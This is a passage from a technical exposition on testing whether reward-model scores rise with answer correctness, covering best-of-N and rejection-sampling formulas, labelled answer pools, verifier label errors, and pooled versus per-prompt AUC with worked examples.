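so a cut-off helps exactly when its point on the ROC curve is above the diagonal. The difference T − F is known as Youden's index. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, use it to measure how far selection falls short of the best achievable accuracy. They also limit how far the selected answers may depart from what the generator would normally produce, because rejection sampling makes each accepted answer 1/a times as likely as before. As they relax this limit, the shortfall at first grows, since the ideal selection improves faster than the real one. It may then shrink if the cut-off separates the two groups well enough, and finally it levels off. A single point on the ROC curve therefore doesn't determine the shortfall when such a limit applies.

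Many systems cap the number of answers they sample. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a rule that generates N answers, returns one of the accepted answers at random, and fails if there are none. It succeeds with probability (p·T/a)·(1 − (1 − a)^N). In the example, accepting middle and high scores gives 63% at N = 2 and 73% at N = 4, with a ceiling of 75%. The paper also shows that accepting wrong answers lowers the success rate by at most N·F, which is 8 percentage points when F = 1% and N = 8. The main risk at small N is that no correct answer passes, but as N grows, the success rate approaches a ceiling set by false acceptances.

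For best-of-N, Dorner and colleagues derive the formula

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)·N·∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF,

where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)) is the chance that a random answer scores below the cut-off with false positive rate F. The term after the minus sign is the probability that an incorrect answer wins. Any of the N answers could be the winner, it is incorrect with probability 1 − p, and the other N − 1 must all score lower.

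With N = 2, the formula depends on the ROC curve only through the area under it, and the improvement over a random pick is p(1 − p)(2·AUC − 1). For larger N, two reward models with the same AUC can give very different results. The reward model in the three-score example has an AUC of 0.725, and so does one that gives only two scores, with the higher score going to 72.5% of correct answers and 27.5% of incorrect ones. The pass rate is 50% in both cases.

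| Answers sampled | Three-score example | Two-score model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 3 | 63% | 67% |
| 8 | 48% | 72% |
| Very many | 33% | 72.5% |

The two-score model is monotone, and its accuracy never falls as N grows. Dorner and colleagues prove the same for every concave ROC curve. Gui and colleagues' proof shows that this happens because one more answer changes the selection only if it outscores the current leader, and with monotone scores such an answer is at least as likely to be correct. If correct answers only have stochastically higher scores, the guarantee is weaker. Best-of-N is then never worse than a random pick, because an answer's chance of outscoring N − 1 random others rises with its score. An AUC of at least 0.5 guarantees this weaker result only for N = 2.

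This gives another way to refute monotonicity. If average accuracy over a benchmark truly falls as N grows, h must fall somewhere on at least one prompt, because an average of curves that never fall can't fall either. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy decline beyond about 400 samples, which is evidence against monotonicity if it wasn't sampling noise. But a best-of-N curve that keeps rising doesn't establish monotone scores. If four equally common score bands had success rates of 10%, 50%, 40% and 90%, from lowest to highest score, accuracy would rise at every N despite the drop from 50% to 40%.

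Dorner and colleagues also prove that when the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of answers. As the number of answers grows, both methods approach the same accuracy limit, which is the share of the very highest-scoring answers that are correct. This limit depends on the slope of the ROC curve at (0, 0). If some correct answers outscore every incorrect one, the limit is 100%.

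Results at small N are almost no use for predicting this limit. Dorner and colleagues show that if a scorer's best-of-N limit is below 100%, other scorers can match its accuracy as closely as desired up to any chosen N and then approach 0% or 100%. If the accuracy curve is known to be concave, it can't fall towards 0%, but it could still rise to 100%.

Their experiments use language models that grade each answer from 0 to 10, in place of trained reward models. They sampled 1,000 answers per problem for a few problems from GSM8K, the grade-school math benchmark that Cobbe and colleagues introduced, and the formulas closely matched the simulated accuracies. This mainly confirms the algebra, since the ROC curves and the simulations used the same answers. The differences between graders at larger N are more informative. On one problem, best-of-N accuracy was almost identical for all the graders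 up to N = 3, then differed. Over the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well as graders with few samples per problem, but a noticeable gap opened as the number of samples grew.

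## Building a labelled pool of answers to test on

To test whether the success rate rises with the score, a tester needs many answers to each prompt from a single generator, each scored and labelled correct or incorrect. Answers from different generators should stay separate because the relationship between score and success rate depends on the generator. For example, suppose one generator writes short answers that score 1 or 2 and are correct 70% and 80% of the time, while another writes long answers that score 3 or 4 and are correct 20% and 30% of the time. The success rate rises with the score for each generator, but in a mixed pool it falls from 80% to 20% between scores 2 and 3.

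The low-scored answers need labels too. Records from a search like ADAP aren't enough, because ADAP checks answers from the highest score down and stops at the first correct one. For code, labelling every answer takes much longer than scoring it. Dughmi and colleagues estimate that scoring 42,496 programs took 2 to 3 hours of GPU time, while testing them took 250 to 400 hours of CPU time. Once a pool has labels, researchers can score it with any number of reward models without running the tests again.

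### The main pools

Dughmi and colleagues built two pools for their ADAP experiments. The math pool started with the 60 problems from HMMT's February 2024 and 2025 contests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, wrote 512 solutions to each. Each solution's score is the one Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave its last step, and its label shows whether its final answer matched the correct one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 27 problems at least once, while two other generators, Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, each solved 22.

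The coding pool started with 329 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote 512 programs for each problem, and CodeScaler-8B scored them. The compute estimates cover only the 42,496 programs for the 83 problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved at least once. Establishing that it had solved none of the other 246 also required running tests. At 20 to 30 seconds per program, testing all 168,448 programs would take about 940 to 1,400 hours of CPU time.

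*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides a larger pool with fewer answers per prompt. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. The paper's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each. The prompts come from five benchmarks: MATH, MBPP+ (short Python tasks), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (science) and IFEval (following instructions). MATH and MBPP+ contribute at most 512 prompts each. Four language models generated the answers, but all 32 answers to a given prompt come from the same model. The labels come from unit tests or automatic pattern matching on the answer text.

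The "monkey business" dataset has far more answers per problem, with 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem–generator pairs. The problems come from MATH, GSM8K, CodeContests (competitive programming) and MiniF2F (formal theorem proving). In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) credit the dataset to a 2024 paper by Brown and colleagues on repeated sampling. They scored the answers with six reward models, producing about 173 million scores.

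| Pool | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Answers in a prompt's top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT | 27 of 60 | 512 | about 26 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83 of 329 | 512 | about 26 |
| PPE | 2,555 | 32 | 1 or 2 |
| Monkey business | 2,878 problem–generator pairs | 10,000 | 500 |

The last column shows how closely a tester can examine the highest-scoring answers to a single prompt. If half of the top 5% are correct, the standard error of that share is about 10 percentage points with 512 answers and about 2 points with 10,000. With 32 answers, the top 5% is only one or two answers, so a tester can estimate the share that is correct only by averaging over many prompts.

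Repeatedly drawing subsets from a pool does not add information. To estimate best-of-N accuracy, Yano and colleagues drew N answers from the 10,000 and repeated this 1,000 times. This gives a smooth curve, but every subset comes from the same pool. At N = 5,000 and drawing without replacement, best-of-N would return the pool's highest-scored answer about half the time. The estimate at large N therefore depends heavily on whether a few of the highest-scored answers happen to be correct.

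### Which prompts can be tested

A prompt is useful for the test only if its pool contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer. If the pass rate is p and the generator writes N answers, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N.

The formula gives the same result for a pass rate of 1% as for one of 99%.

| Pass rate | 32 answers | 512 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% or 99.99% | 0.3% | 5% | 63% |
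| 0.1% or 99.9% | 3% | 40% | nearly 100% |
| 1% or 99% | 28% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 10% or 90% | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Pools therefore lose prompts that are too hard or too easy for the generator. Dughmi and colleagues lost 33 of their 60 math problems and 246 of their 329 coding problems for this reason. As generators improve, more prompts drop out because every answer is correct. On a saturated benchmark where the generator answers each prompt correctly 99.9% of the time, only about 3% of prompts would have at least one wrong answer among 32.

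Testers can respond by sampling more answers, choosing harder problems or using a weaker generator. A weaker generator is cheapest, but the results then apply to the kinds of mistakes it makes. PPE has this limitation, since its generators are Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, all from 2024. Newer generators may make mistakes that reward models find harder or easier to recognise.

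A prompt with only one correct answer can stay in the pool, but its within-prompt AUC is weak evidence about the reward model. If one of 512 answers is correct, the AUC is the share of the other 511 that it outscores. Random scores could put that answer anywhere in the ranking, so an AUC of 0.1 or 0.9 could arise by chance.

Frick and colleagues set stricter limits. With some exceptions, they kept only prompts where 10% to 90% of the answers were correct, which means between 4 and 28 out of 32. They did this partly to exclude lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, where an answer can be right even though its reasoning is nonsense.

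This filter doesn't bias the comparison within a prompt, because it depends only on how many answers are correct. If 8 of the 32 answers are correct, their scores are a random sample of the scores that correct answers to that prompt receive, and the same is true of the 24 incorrect ones. But the filter limits which prompts the results cover. Scores are most useful to a search when correct answers are rare, and PPE has few prompts like that, though the HMMT and LiveCodeBench pools keep such prompts.

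### Filtering by score

Filtering answers by their scores can remove the cases a tester wants to find, where an incorrect answer outscores a correct one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) applied such a filter to GSM8K answers in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. For each problem, they paired a randomly chosen correct answer with the highest-scored incorrect one, and kept the pair only if the correct answer scored at least 2 points higher. They explain that the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially, so a notable fraction of correct answers scored below incorrect answers to the same problem.

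The filter suited Pukdee and colleagues, who wanted to know how well newly trained reward models learned an existing model's ranking. Pairs on which the existing model disagreed with the labels would have confused the results. But the filtered pairs can't be used to test the existing model itself. The filter kept only pairs in which that model scored the correct answer higher, so it would get a perfect result however poor its scores were overall.

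The filter can also remove whole prompts. In the earlier three-score example, two incorrect answers had the high score and no correct answer outscored them, so the filter would always discard the prompt, including the 19 of its 100 correct–incorrect pairs in which the incorrect answer scored higher. A tester can avoid this by running the test on all the scored answers before applying any score-based filter.

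### How often the labels are wrong

So far, "correct" has meant accepted by the verifier. To study the verifier's mistakes, it helps to distinguish its label from whether the answer is actually correct. A false positive is an incorrect answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects.

Both kinds of error can occur in coding and math. A buggy program passes if no test triggers the bug, while a correct but slow program can exceed the time limit, which Dughmi and colleagues set at 15 seconds per test. In math, exact string matching rejects "0.5" if the published answer is "1/2", and it accepts a lucky guess. A proof checker, which can verify the formal proofs in MiniF2F, avoids false positives.

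In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured false positives on two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They counted a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed those in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests for the same tasks. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list but also rounded decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

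HumanEval's original tests accepted 25% of the incorrect programs written by Llama 3.1 8B. Stroebl and colleagues report no false negatives, but they had already excluded 14 tasks where programs failed the original tests and passed the extended ones. The false positives were concentrated in certain tasks. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than 10% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. Weaker models also produced more false positives, so a test suite's error rate depends on both the task and the model.

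These 2024 figures are for the original test suites, so they don't apply to LiveCodeBench, which has its own hidden tests, or to PPE, which uses the extended MBPP+ tests. But the extended tests had faults too. On 28 MBPP+ tasks, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because the code that compared outputs crashed on large numbers. A fault like this leaves a task with no program labelled correct, so the task drops out of the pool.

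### What label errors do to the test

Let α be the false-positive rate, the share of incorrect answers that the verifier accepts. Let β be the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. Suppose first that neither rate depends on the score. Among answers with score r, a share h(r) are correct, and the verifier accepts 1 − β of these. The other 1 − h(r) are incorrect, and it accepts α of those. The observed success rate is therefore

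(1 − β)·h(r) + α·(1 − h(r)) = α + (1 − α − β)·h(r).

If α + β is less than 1, the observed rate rises and falls with h, so the verifier's errors neither create nor hide a violation of monotonicity. At α + β = 1 the observed curve is flat. Above 1 it is inverted, but that would require a verifier that accepts incorrect answers more often than correct ones.

The errors do make violations harder to detect, because they multiply every difference by 1 − α − β. For the imaginary reward model that is bad at the top, α = 25% and β = 0 would make the drop from 70% to 40% look like a drop from 77.5% to 55%, which is 22.5 points instead of 30. Detecting the smaller drop with the same confidence takes about two-thirds more answers.

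AUC can suffer much more. When β = 0, the answers labelled incorrect really are incorrect, but only a share

p / (p + α·(1 − p))

of those labelled correct really are correct. The false positives have the same scores as other incorrect answers, so they contribute an AUC of 0.5, and the distance of the observed AUC from 0.5 shrinks by this factor. With α = 25% and a true AUC of 0.80, the observed AUC is 0.72 at a pass rate of 40% but only 0.55 at a pass rate of 5%. A low AUC on a hard prompt may therefore be the fault of the labels rather than the reward model.

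False positives can also bring unsolvable prompts into the pool. Suppose that all 512 of a generator's answers to a prompt are wrong. A verifier that accepts 0.5% of wrong answers has a 92% chance of accepting at least one of them. A rule that keeps every prompt with at least one accepted answer would then keep this prompt, and its AUC would measure how the reward model ranks wrongly accepted answers against other wrong answers. Prompts with only one or two accepted answers are few enough to check by hand.

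### Errors that depend on the score

The reassuring result for the direction of the curve no longer holds if the error rates change with the score. With β = 0 and a false-positive rate α(r) that depends on the score, the observed success rate is

1 − (1 − α(r))·(1 − h(r)).

If α rises with the score, test errors can hide a drop in correctness. In the earlier example, the reward model's success rate drops from 70% in the fourth band to 40% in the highest. If the tests catch every incorrect program in the fourth band but miss 60% of those in the highest, the observed rates are 70% and 76%, and the success rate appears to rise with the score. This could happen if the highest-scored incorrect programs fail only on unusual inputs. A reward model trained on test results, such as CodeScaler, may make the problem worse. If some of the programs that passed the tests in its training data were wrong,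 it may have learned to give similar programs high scores.

If α falls as the score rises, the errors can create a violation instead. Suppose the true success rate rises from 50% to 60% between two score bands, while the false-positive rate falls from 40% to zero. The observed rate then falls from 70% to 60%. In math, this can happen when a process reward model gives low scores to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which raises the observed success rate in the low-score bands.

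Stroebl and colleagues found that programs passing only the original tests were less readable than correct programs, with worse variable naming, line lengths and commenting. A reward model that favours readable code might therefore score them lower than correct programs. But finding out whether α depends on the score requires comparing them with the incorrect programs that the tests caught, rather than with correct ones.

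A tester can find out by checking a random sample of answers from each score band with a stricter verifier. If false negatives are rare, only the accepted answers need this second check. The true success rate in a band is then the observed rate multiplied by the share of accepted answers that pass the second check. In the hidden-violation example, the tests accepted 76% of the programs in the highest band. A second check would confirm about 53% of those, which recovers the true success rate of 40%.

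## Testing across the whole benchmark

A tester with labelled answers usually starts by looking at all the prompts together, because the labels for a single prompt are noisy. The tester can average correctness at each rank, compare the top few answers with a random few, or pool the raw scores, which is the easiest method but the most likely to mislead.

### The averaged rank curve

This test has three steps:

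1. For each prompt, sort the answers from the highest score to the lowest.
2. At each rank, record 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. At each rank, average these numbers over the prompts.

The rank profile gives the share of prompts on which the answer at each rank is correct. If prompts have different numbers of answers, the tester divides each rank by the number of answers to that prompt and plots the share correct against that fraction.

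If the scores are monotone on a prompt, the answer at each rank is at least as likely to be correct as the one below it. If this holds for every prompt, it also holds for the average over prompts, so the true curve can only fall or stay level from the top rank to the bottom. If the measured curve rises by more than chance can explain, the scores aren't monotone on at least one prompt.

Tied scores can make the curve look better than it should if the software leaves tied answers in the order they were stored and correct answers happen to be stored first. Putting tied answers in random order avoids this. In PPE, Gui and colleagues found that a typical reward model gave at least two answers the same score on 73% of a benchmark's prompts. The fourth- and fifth-ranked answers tied on only 7% of prompts, so ties matter less for tests of the top four answers.

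The rank curve also determines the accuracy of best-of-N. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. When a tester draws N answers from a pool of n without replacement, the winner is the answer ranked k in the whole pool with probability

C(n − k, N − 1) / C(n, N).

Weighting the curve by these probabilities gives the best-of-N accuracy. At N = 1 every rank counts equally, and at N = n only the top rank counts.

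### Top-k coverage

ADAP stops at the first correct answer, so it matters how soon one appears. Top-k coverage measures this as the share of prompts whose k highest-scored answers include at least one correct answer.

The baseline is the coverage of k randomly chosen answers. If m of a prompt's n answers are correct, the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives a random set of k answers the following chance of including a correct one:

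1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k).

For example, if 8 of 512 answers are correct, ten random answers include a correct one 14.7% of the time.

A tester has to calculate this baseline for each prompt and then average the results. Suppose two prompts have 100 answers each, with 90 correct on one and 10 on the other. Five random answers include at least one correct answer almost 100% of the time on the first prompt and 41.6% of the time on the second, for an average of 70.8%. Using the overall pass rate of 50% for both prompts would give a baseline of 97.2%, which could make useful scores look worse than random.

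If scores are monotone, top-k coverage is never below this baseline, apart from sampling error. But scores can beat the baseline without being monotone. Suppose the success rate in the highest band of the imaginary reward model that is bad at the top were 50% instead of 40%. The top answer in a large pool would then be correct about 50% of the time, compared with 42% for a random pick, and coverage would beat the baseline for larger k too. The scores still wouldn't be monotone, because the success rate would drop from 70% in the second-highest band to 50% in the highest.

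### ADAP's coding and math results

Dughmi and colleagues ran both tests on their pools of 83 coding problems and 27 math problems. They report that the averaged rank curve falls from the top rank to the bottom, and that the top-ranked answer is several times as likely to be correct as a random one. In coding, top-k coverage was well above the random baseline at k = 1 and stayed above it for the small values of k that matter most to ADAP. In math, the scores were less informative, but coverage was above the baseline throughout.

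These results are good evidence of a downward trend, but not of a fall at every rank. With 27 math problems, the share at each rank is an average of 27 zeros and ones, so it can change only in steps of 3.7 percentage points. If the true share is 20%, the standard error is about 8 points at a single rank and about 11 points for the difference between two neighbouring ranks. With 83 coding problems, these standard errors are about 4 and 6 points.

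The plots smooth this noise with a rolling mean, which averages each value with those at nearby ranks, but they have no error bars. A rolling mean makes the trend easier to see, but it also flattens any feature narrower than its window. With a window of 25 ranks, for example, a 20-point drop confined to the top five ranks would lower the average by only 4 points. A drop there could do the most harm, because a search checks those answers first.

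A more reliable method is to divide the ranks into ten bands of about 51 answers and calculate the difference between neighbouring bands on each prompt. Averaging these differences over prompts cancels out variation in difficulty. The tester can estimate the error by repeatedly drawing whole prompts at random with replacement and recalculating the average, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do for their selection results. Drawing individual answers instead would ignore the variation between prompts and make the result look too certain.

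Dughmi and colleagues say the same pattern held for their two other math generators, but they don't show those curves. The coding result may also overstate CodeScaler's performance. According to Zhu and colleagues, its training data included LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to July 2024. Dughmi and colleagues don't give the dates of their LiveCodeBench problems, so CodeScaler may have been trained on programs for some of them.

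### Pooled scores and CodeScaler's checks

A tester pools the answers to all prompts, divides them into bins by score, and plots the share of correct answers in each bin. Pooled AUC summarizes the same data in one number.

Zhu and colleagues evaluated CodeScaler using records of Qwen3-8B-Base's reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote programs for DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems. CodeScaler had an AUC of 0.879, and its scores averaged 10.94 for correct programs and 3.77 for incorrect ones.

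These two figures express almost the same finding. The averages differ by 1.71 standard deviations, and two normal distributions with equal spreads that far apart would have an AUC of 0.89. Neither figure shows whether the success rate keeps rising at the highest scores.

The test has two weaknesses besides the doubt about whether the compared programs solve the same problem. Reinforcement learning changes the generator, so programs from later in training are likely to be correct more often. CodeScaler can therefore score higher in a pooled comparison by telling late programs from early ones. CodeScaler's training pairs also came from a reinforcement learning run with the same generator and problems, so it may have been trained on some of the test programs.

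In the third check, the top-scored program in each group was correct 79.8% of the time. This check avoids pooling because each group contains programs for a single problem. However, Zhu and colleagues don't report the average pass rate of the same groups, so the figure doesn't show how much choosing by score improves on a random pick. The improvement would be almost 30 points if half the programs in every group were correct, but zero if the average pass rate were also 79.8%.

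It would also help to know how many groups contained both correct and incorrect programs, since the choice of program matters only in those groups. Suppose every program was correct in 60% of groups, none was correct in 15%, and half were correct in the remaining 25%. A random pick would be correct 72.5% of the time, so CodeScaler's overall advantage would be only 7.3 points. In the mixed groups, however, CodeScaler would pick a correct program 79% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick.

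### How pooling can hide a bad ranking

A hypothetical benchmark with one hard and one easy prompt shows how badly pooling can mislead. Each prompt has 100 answers.

| Prompt | Score | Correct answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 8 of 50 | 16% |
| Hard | 2 | 2 of 50 | 4% |
| Easy | 9 | 48 of 50 | 96% |
| Easy | 10 | 42 of 50 | 84% |

On both prompts, the answers with the higher score are correct less often. The AUC within each prompt is 0.33, and best-of-N is worse than a random pick. With many samples, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches 84% on the easy prompt, where the pass rate is 90%, and 4% on the hard prompt, where the pass rate is 10%.

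The pooled AUC is nevertheless 0.87. The 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers form 10,000 correct-incorrect pairs. In 8,100 of them, the correct answer is from the easy prompt and the incorrect one is from the hard prompt, so the correct answer always scores higher. In another 100 pairs, the prompts are reversed, and the correct answer always scores lower. In the remaining 1,800, both answers are from the same prompt, and the correct answer wins 600 times, counting each tie as half a win. The pooled AUC is therefore (8,100 + 600)/10,000. It is high because the scores separate the easy prompt from the hard one.

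Binning can also hide the problem. With one bin for scores up to 5 and another for higher scores, the success rate rises from 10% to 90%. Narrow bins show the two drops in this example, but only because the prompts' scores don't overlap.

Suppose there are nine prompts with pass rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Answers to the first prompt score 1 or 2, answers to the second score 2 or 3, and so on. On every prompt, half the answers get the higher score, and these are correct 12 percentage points less often than the other half. When the prompts are pooled, the success rate drops from 16% at a score of 1 to 15% at a score of 2, rises by 10 points at each step to 85% at a score of 9, and drops to 84% at a score of 10. The pooled curve looks almost monotone even though the ranking is reversed on all nine prompts.

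### How pooling can hide a good ranking

The opposite error can happen because Bradley–Terry training determines the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant. A reward model can therefore give high scores to all the answers to a hard prompt and low scores to all the answers to an easy one, even if it ranks the answers to each prompt well.

Suppose the easy prompt now has scores of 1 and 2, with success rates of 84% and 96%, while the hard prompt has scores of 9 and 10, with success rates of 4% and 16%. Within each prompt, higher-scored answers are correct more often, but the pooled AUC is only 0.13.

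| Example | Pooled AUC | AUC within each prompt | Correct in the top half of ranks, averaged over prompts | Correct in the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad ranking, easy prompt scores higher | 0.87 | 0.33 | 44% | 56% |
| Good ranking, hard prompt scores higher | 0.13 | 0.67 | 56% | 44% |

The averaged ranks give the right verdict in both cases because each prompt's answers are ranked separately, which removes the constant.

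Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a smaller conflict of this kind in real reward models. They trained two versions of a reward model from Qwen3-1.7B on human helpfulness ratings. The first version learned only the differences between answers to the same prompt, while the second also learned to match each prompt's average rating. The first version ordered pairs from the same prompt slightly better, with 76.1% accuracy compared with 75.3%. But when each version selected the top 30% of answers across all prompts, the first version's selection had an average rating 0.118 points lower on the scale from 0 to 4.

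They also repeated the experiment on IFEval, subtracting each prompt's average score. The share of selected answers that passed IFEval's automatic check fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six main reward models. The original per-prompt constants therefore contained useful information about which prompts had good answers, although the training objective doesn't require this.

When a reward model is trained to predict whether each answer is correct, the labels determine the level of its scores as well as their order. A good model should therefore give higher scores to answers to easy prompts. Its pooled AUC then reflects both how well it recognises easy prompts and how well it ranks the answers to each prompt. Only the ranking helps a search that works on one prompt at a time.

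### PPE's original measures

When Frick and colleagues introduced PPE in 2024, they tried to make scores from different prompts comparable by rescaling each prompt's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1 before calculating AUC. They appear to have pooled the rescaled scores across prompts, since rescaling wouldn't change an AUC calculated within one prompt.

This removes the constant, but a pooled AUC can still be too low. Suppose two prompts have pass rates of 90% and 10%, and a reward model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one within each prompt. If its rescaled scores for each prompt are evenly spread between 0 and 1, correct answers to the easy prompt score from 0.1 to 1, and incorrect answers to the hard prompt score from 0 to 0.9. The overlap reduces the pooled AUC to 0.68, even though the AUC within each prompt is 1.

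Frick and colleagues also measured pair accuracy in a way that avoids this problem. For each prompt, they sampled five pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer and counted how often the correct answer scored higher. The table shows both measures for four of their 13 trained reward models.

| Reward model | MATH: AUC | MATH: pair accuracy | MBPP+: AUC | MBPP+: pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
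| Athene-RM-70B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

All 13 reward models had an AUC above 0.5 on MATH, ranging from 0.53 to 0.76. On the MBPP+ coding tasks, AUCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.71, and three models were below 0.5. InternLM2-7B-Reward also had a pair accuracy of only 0.44, so its low AUC isn't just a result of pooling.

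Frick and colleagues also calculated what they call best-of-K curves, which show best-of-N accuracy as the number of samples rises from 1 to 32. They reported the highest point on each curve and the value at K = 32. The highest point alone can be misleading because it may be at K = 1, where there is only one sample and the reward model has no effect on accuracy.

For answers written by Claude 3 Haiku, the highest points of InternLM2-7B-Reward's curves averaged 56.5% over the five benchmarks, but the curves averaged only 46.2% at K = 32. A gap in this direction appeared for every trained reward model and every generator. Noise explains part of it, because picking the highest point on a noisy curve favours lucky values. But many of the MBPP+ curves visibly declined, which is evidence that correctness does not always rise with score. Gui and colleagues later examined the top-ranked answers in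 PPE directly and found that some reward models' highest-scored programs were correct less often than average.

The next year, Malik and colleagues built most of RewardBench 2 from prompts with one correct and three incorrect answers, so a random pick succeeds 25% of the time. Across 113 reward models, scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 performance on other tasks. This makes it useful for choosing between reward models, but it can't show how one generator's success rate changes with the reward-model score, because it mainly tests whether the correct answer gets the highest score and its answers come from many models.

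### What averaged ranks can hide

The averaged rank curve removes the constants, but it also combines prompts that the reward model ranks well with prompts that it ranks badly. Suppose that on 80% of prompts the success rates from the highest score band to the lowest are 70%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 10%, and that on the other 20% the order is reversed. The averaged rates are 58%, 46%, 40%, 34% and 22%. The curve falls at every step, even though the assumption fails on one prompt in five.

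In this example, the curve falls as long as fewer than half of the prompts are reversed. On a benchmark of 27 prompts, 13 could be reversed and the true average would still fall at every step, from 41.1% in the highest band to 38.9% in the lowest. Top-k coverage has the same weakness, because large gains on some prompts can outweigh losses on others. Dughmi and colleagues' AUCs for individual problems suggest that the ranking may be reversed on some of the math problems.

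Failures on hard prompts are the easiest to miss because these prompts have few correct answers to affect the average. Suppose one of 27 prompts has only five correct answers out of 512, and all five are in the lowest ranks. They raise the averaged curve by 3.7 points at those five ranks only. A search from the top rank down would need 508 verifier runs to find a correct answer.

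## Testing within individual prompts

An averaged rank curve can fall at every rank even when the scores are misleading on some prompts, so a tester also has to check each prompt separately. Dughmi and colleagues did this by calculating an AUC for each problem.

### The AUC of one prompt and its sampling error

If a prompt has n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect answers, they form n₁·n₀ correct–incorrect pairs, and

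AUC = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (n₁·n₀).

Take a pool of eight answers, three of them correct.

| Score | 9.1 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The correct answer with a score of 9.1 outscores all five incorrect ones. The correct answer at 7.7 outscores three and ties with one, which counts as half, for a total of 3.5. The correct answer at 5.2 outscores two. The AUC is therefore 10.5/15 = 0.70.

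That looks like a useful reward model, but random scores often look just as useful. Of the 56 ways to choose which three of the eight answers are correct, 13 (23%) give an AUC of at least 0.70.

If the scores have nothing to do with correctness, all such choices are equally likely. The AUC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀)),

or slightly less when there are ties. For the pool of eight it is 0.22. The table shows how much the AUC would vary by chance in pools of 512 answers, the size that Dughmi and colleagues used.

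| Correct answers out of 512 | Standard deviation | Range that contains 95% of AUCs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.03–0.97 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.11–0.89 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.32–0.68 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.42–0.58 |

When correct answers are rare, the error depends almost entirely on the number of correct answers. Ten correct answers among 10,000 give a standard deviation of 0.09, the same as ten among 512. Sampling more answers to a hard prompt reduces the error only because it produces more correct ones.

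### ADAP's results for individual problems

Dughmi and colleagues report how the AUCs were distributed over the problems in each pool.

| | Coding | Math |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 83 | 27 |
| Mean AUC | 0.865 | 0.597 |
| Median AUC | 0.915 | 0.609 |
| Middle half of the AUCs | 0.779–0.980 | 0.443–0.785 |
| Share above 0.5 | 96% | 70% |
| Problems not above 0.5 | 3 | 8 |

The last row gives the percentages as counts. In coding, CodeScaler ranked correct programs well on most problems. In math, most of the eight problems with an AUC at or below 0.5 were clearly below it, since about a quarter of all the math problems had an AUC of 0.443 or less.

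Random scores would give 19 or more of the 27 problems an AUC above 0.5 only about 2.6% of the time, so the math scores probably carry some information on average. It is much harder to say how many of the eight low AUCs are real, because Dughmi and colleagues don't report the number of correct answers or a confidence interval for any problem.

We can roughly estimate how much the AUC truly varies between problems from the spread of the observed AUCs. If they were normally distributed, the middle half of the math results would imply a standard deviation of about 0.25. Some of that spread is sampling error, so we subtract the sampling variance from the observed variance (0.064, using the unrounded standard deviation) to get the true variance. The next table shows the result for four cases, each assuming that all 27 problems have the same number of correct answers.

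| Correct answers per problem | Standard deviation from sampling | Standard deviation of true AUCs | Problems with a true AUC below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | about 7 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.24 | about 9 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.25 | about 9 |

If nearly every problem had a single correct answer, sampling error would explain the whole spread, and the reward model might be slightly better than chance on all of them. If most problems had ten or more correct answers, the ranking would truly be reversed on about a third of the benchmark. Without these counts, we can't tell whether the math result is harmless or a serious failure.

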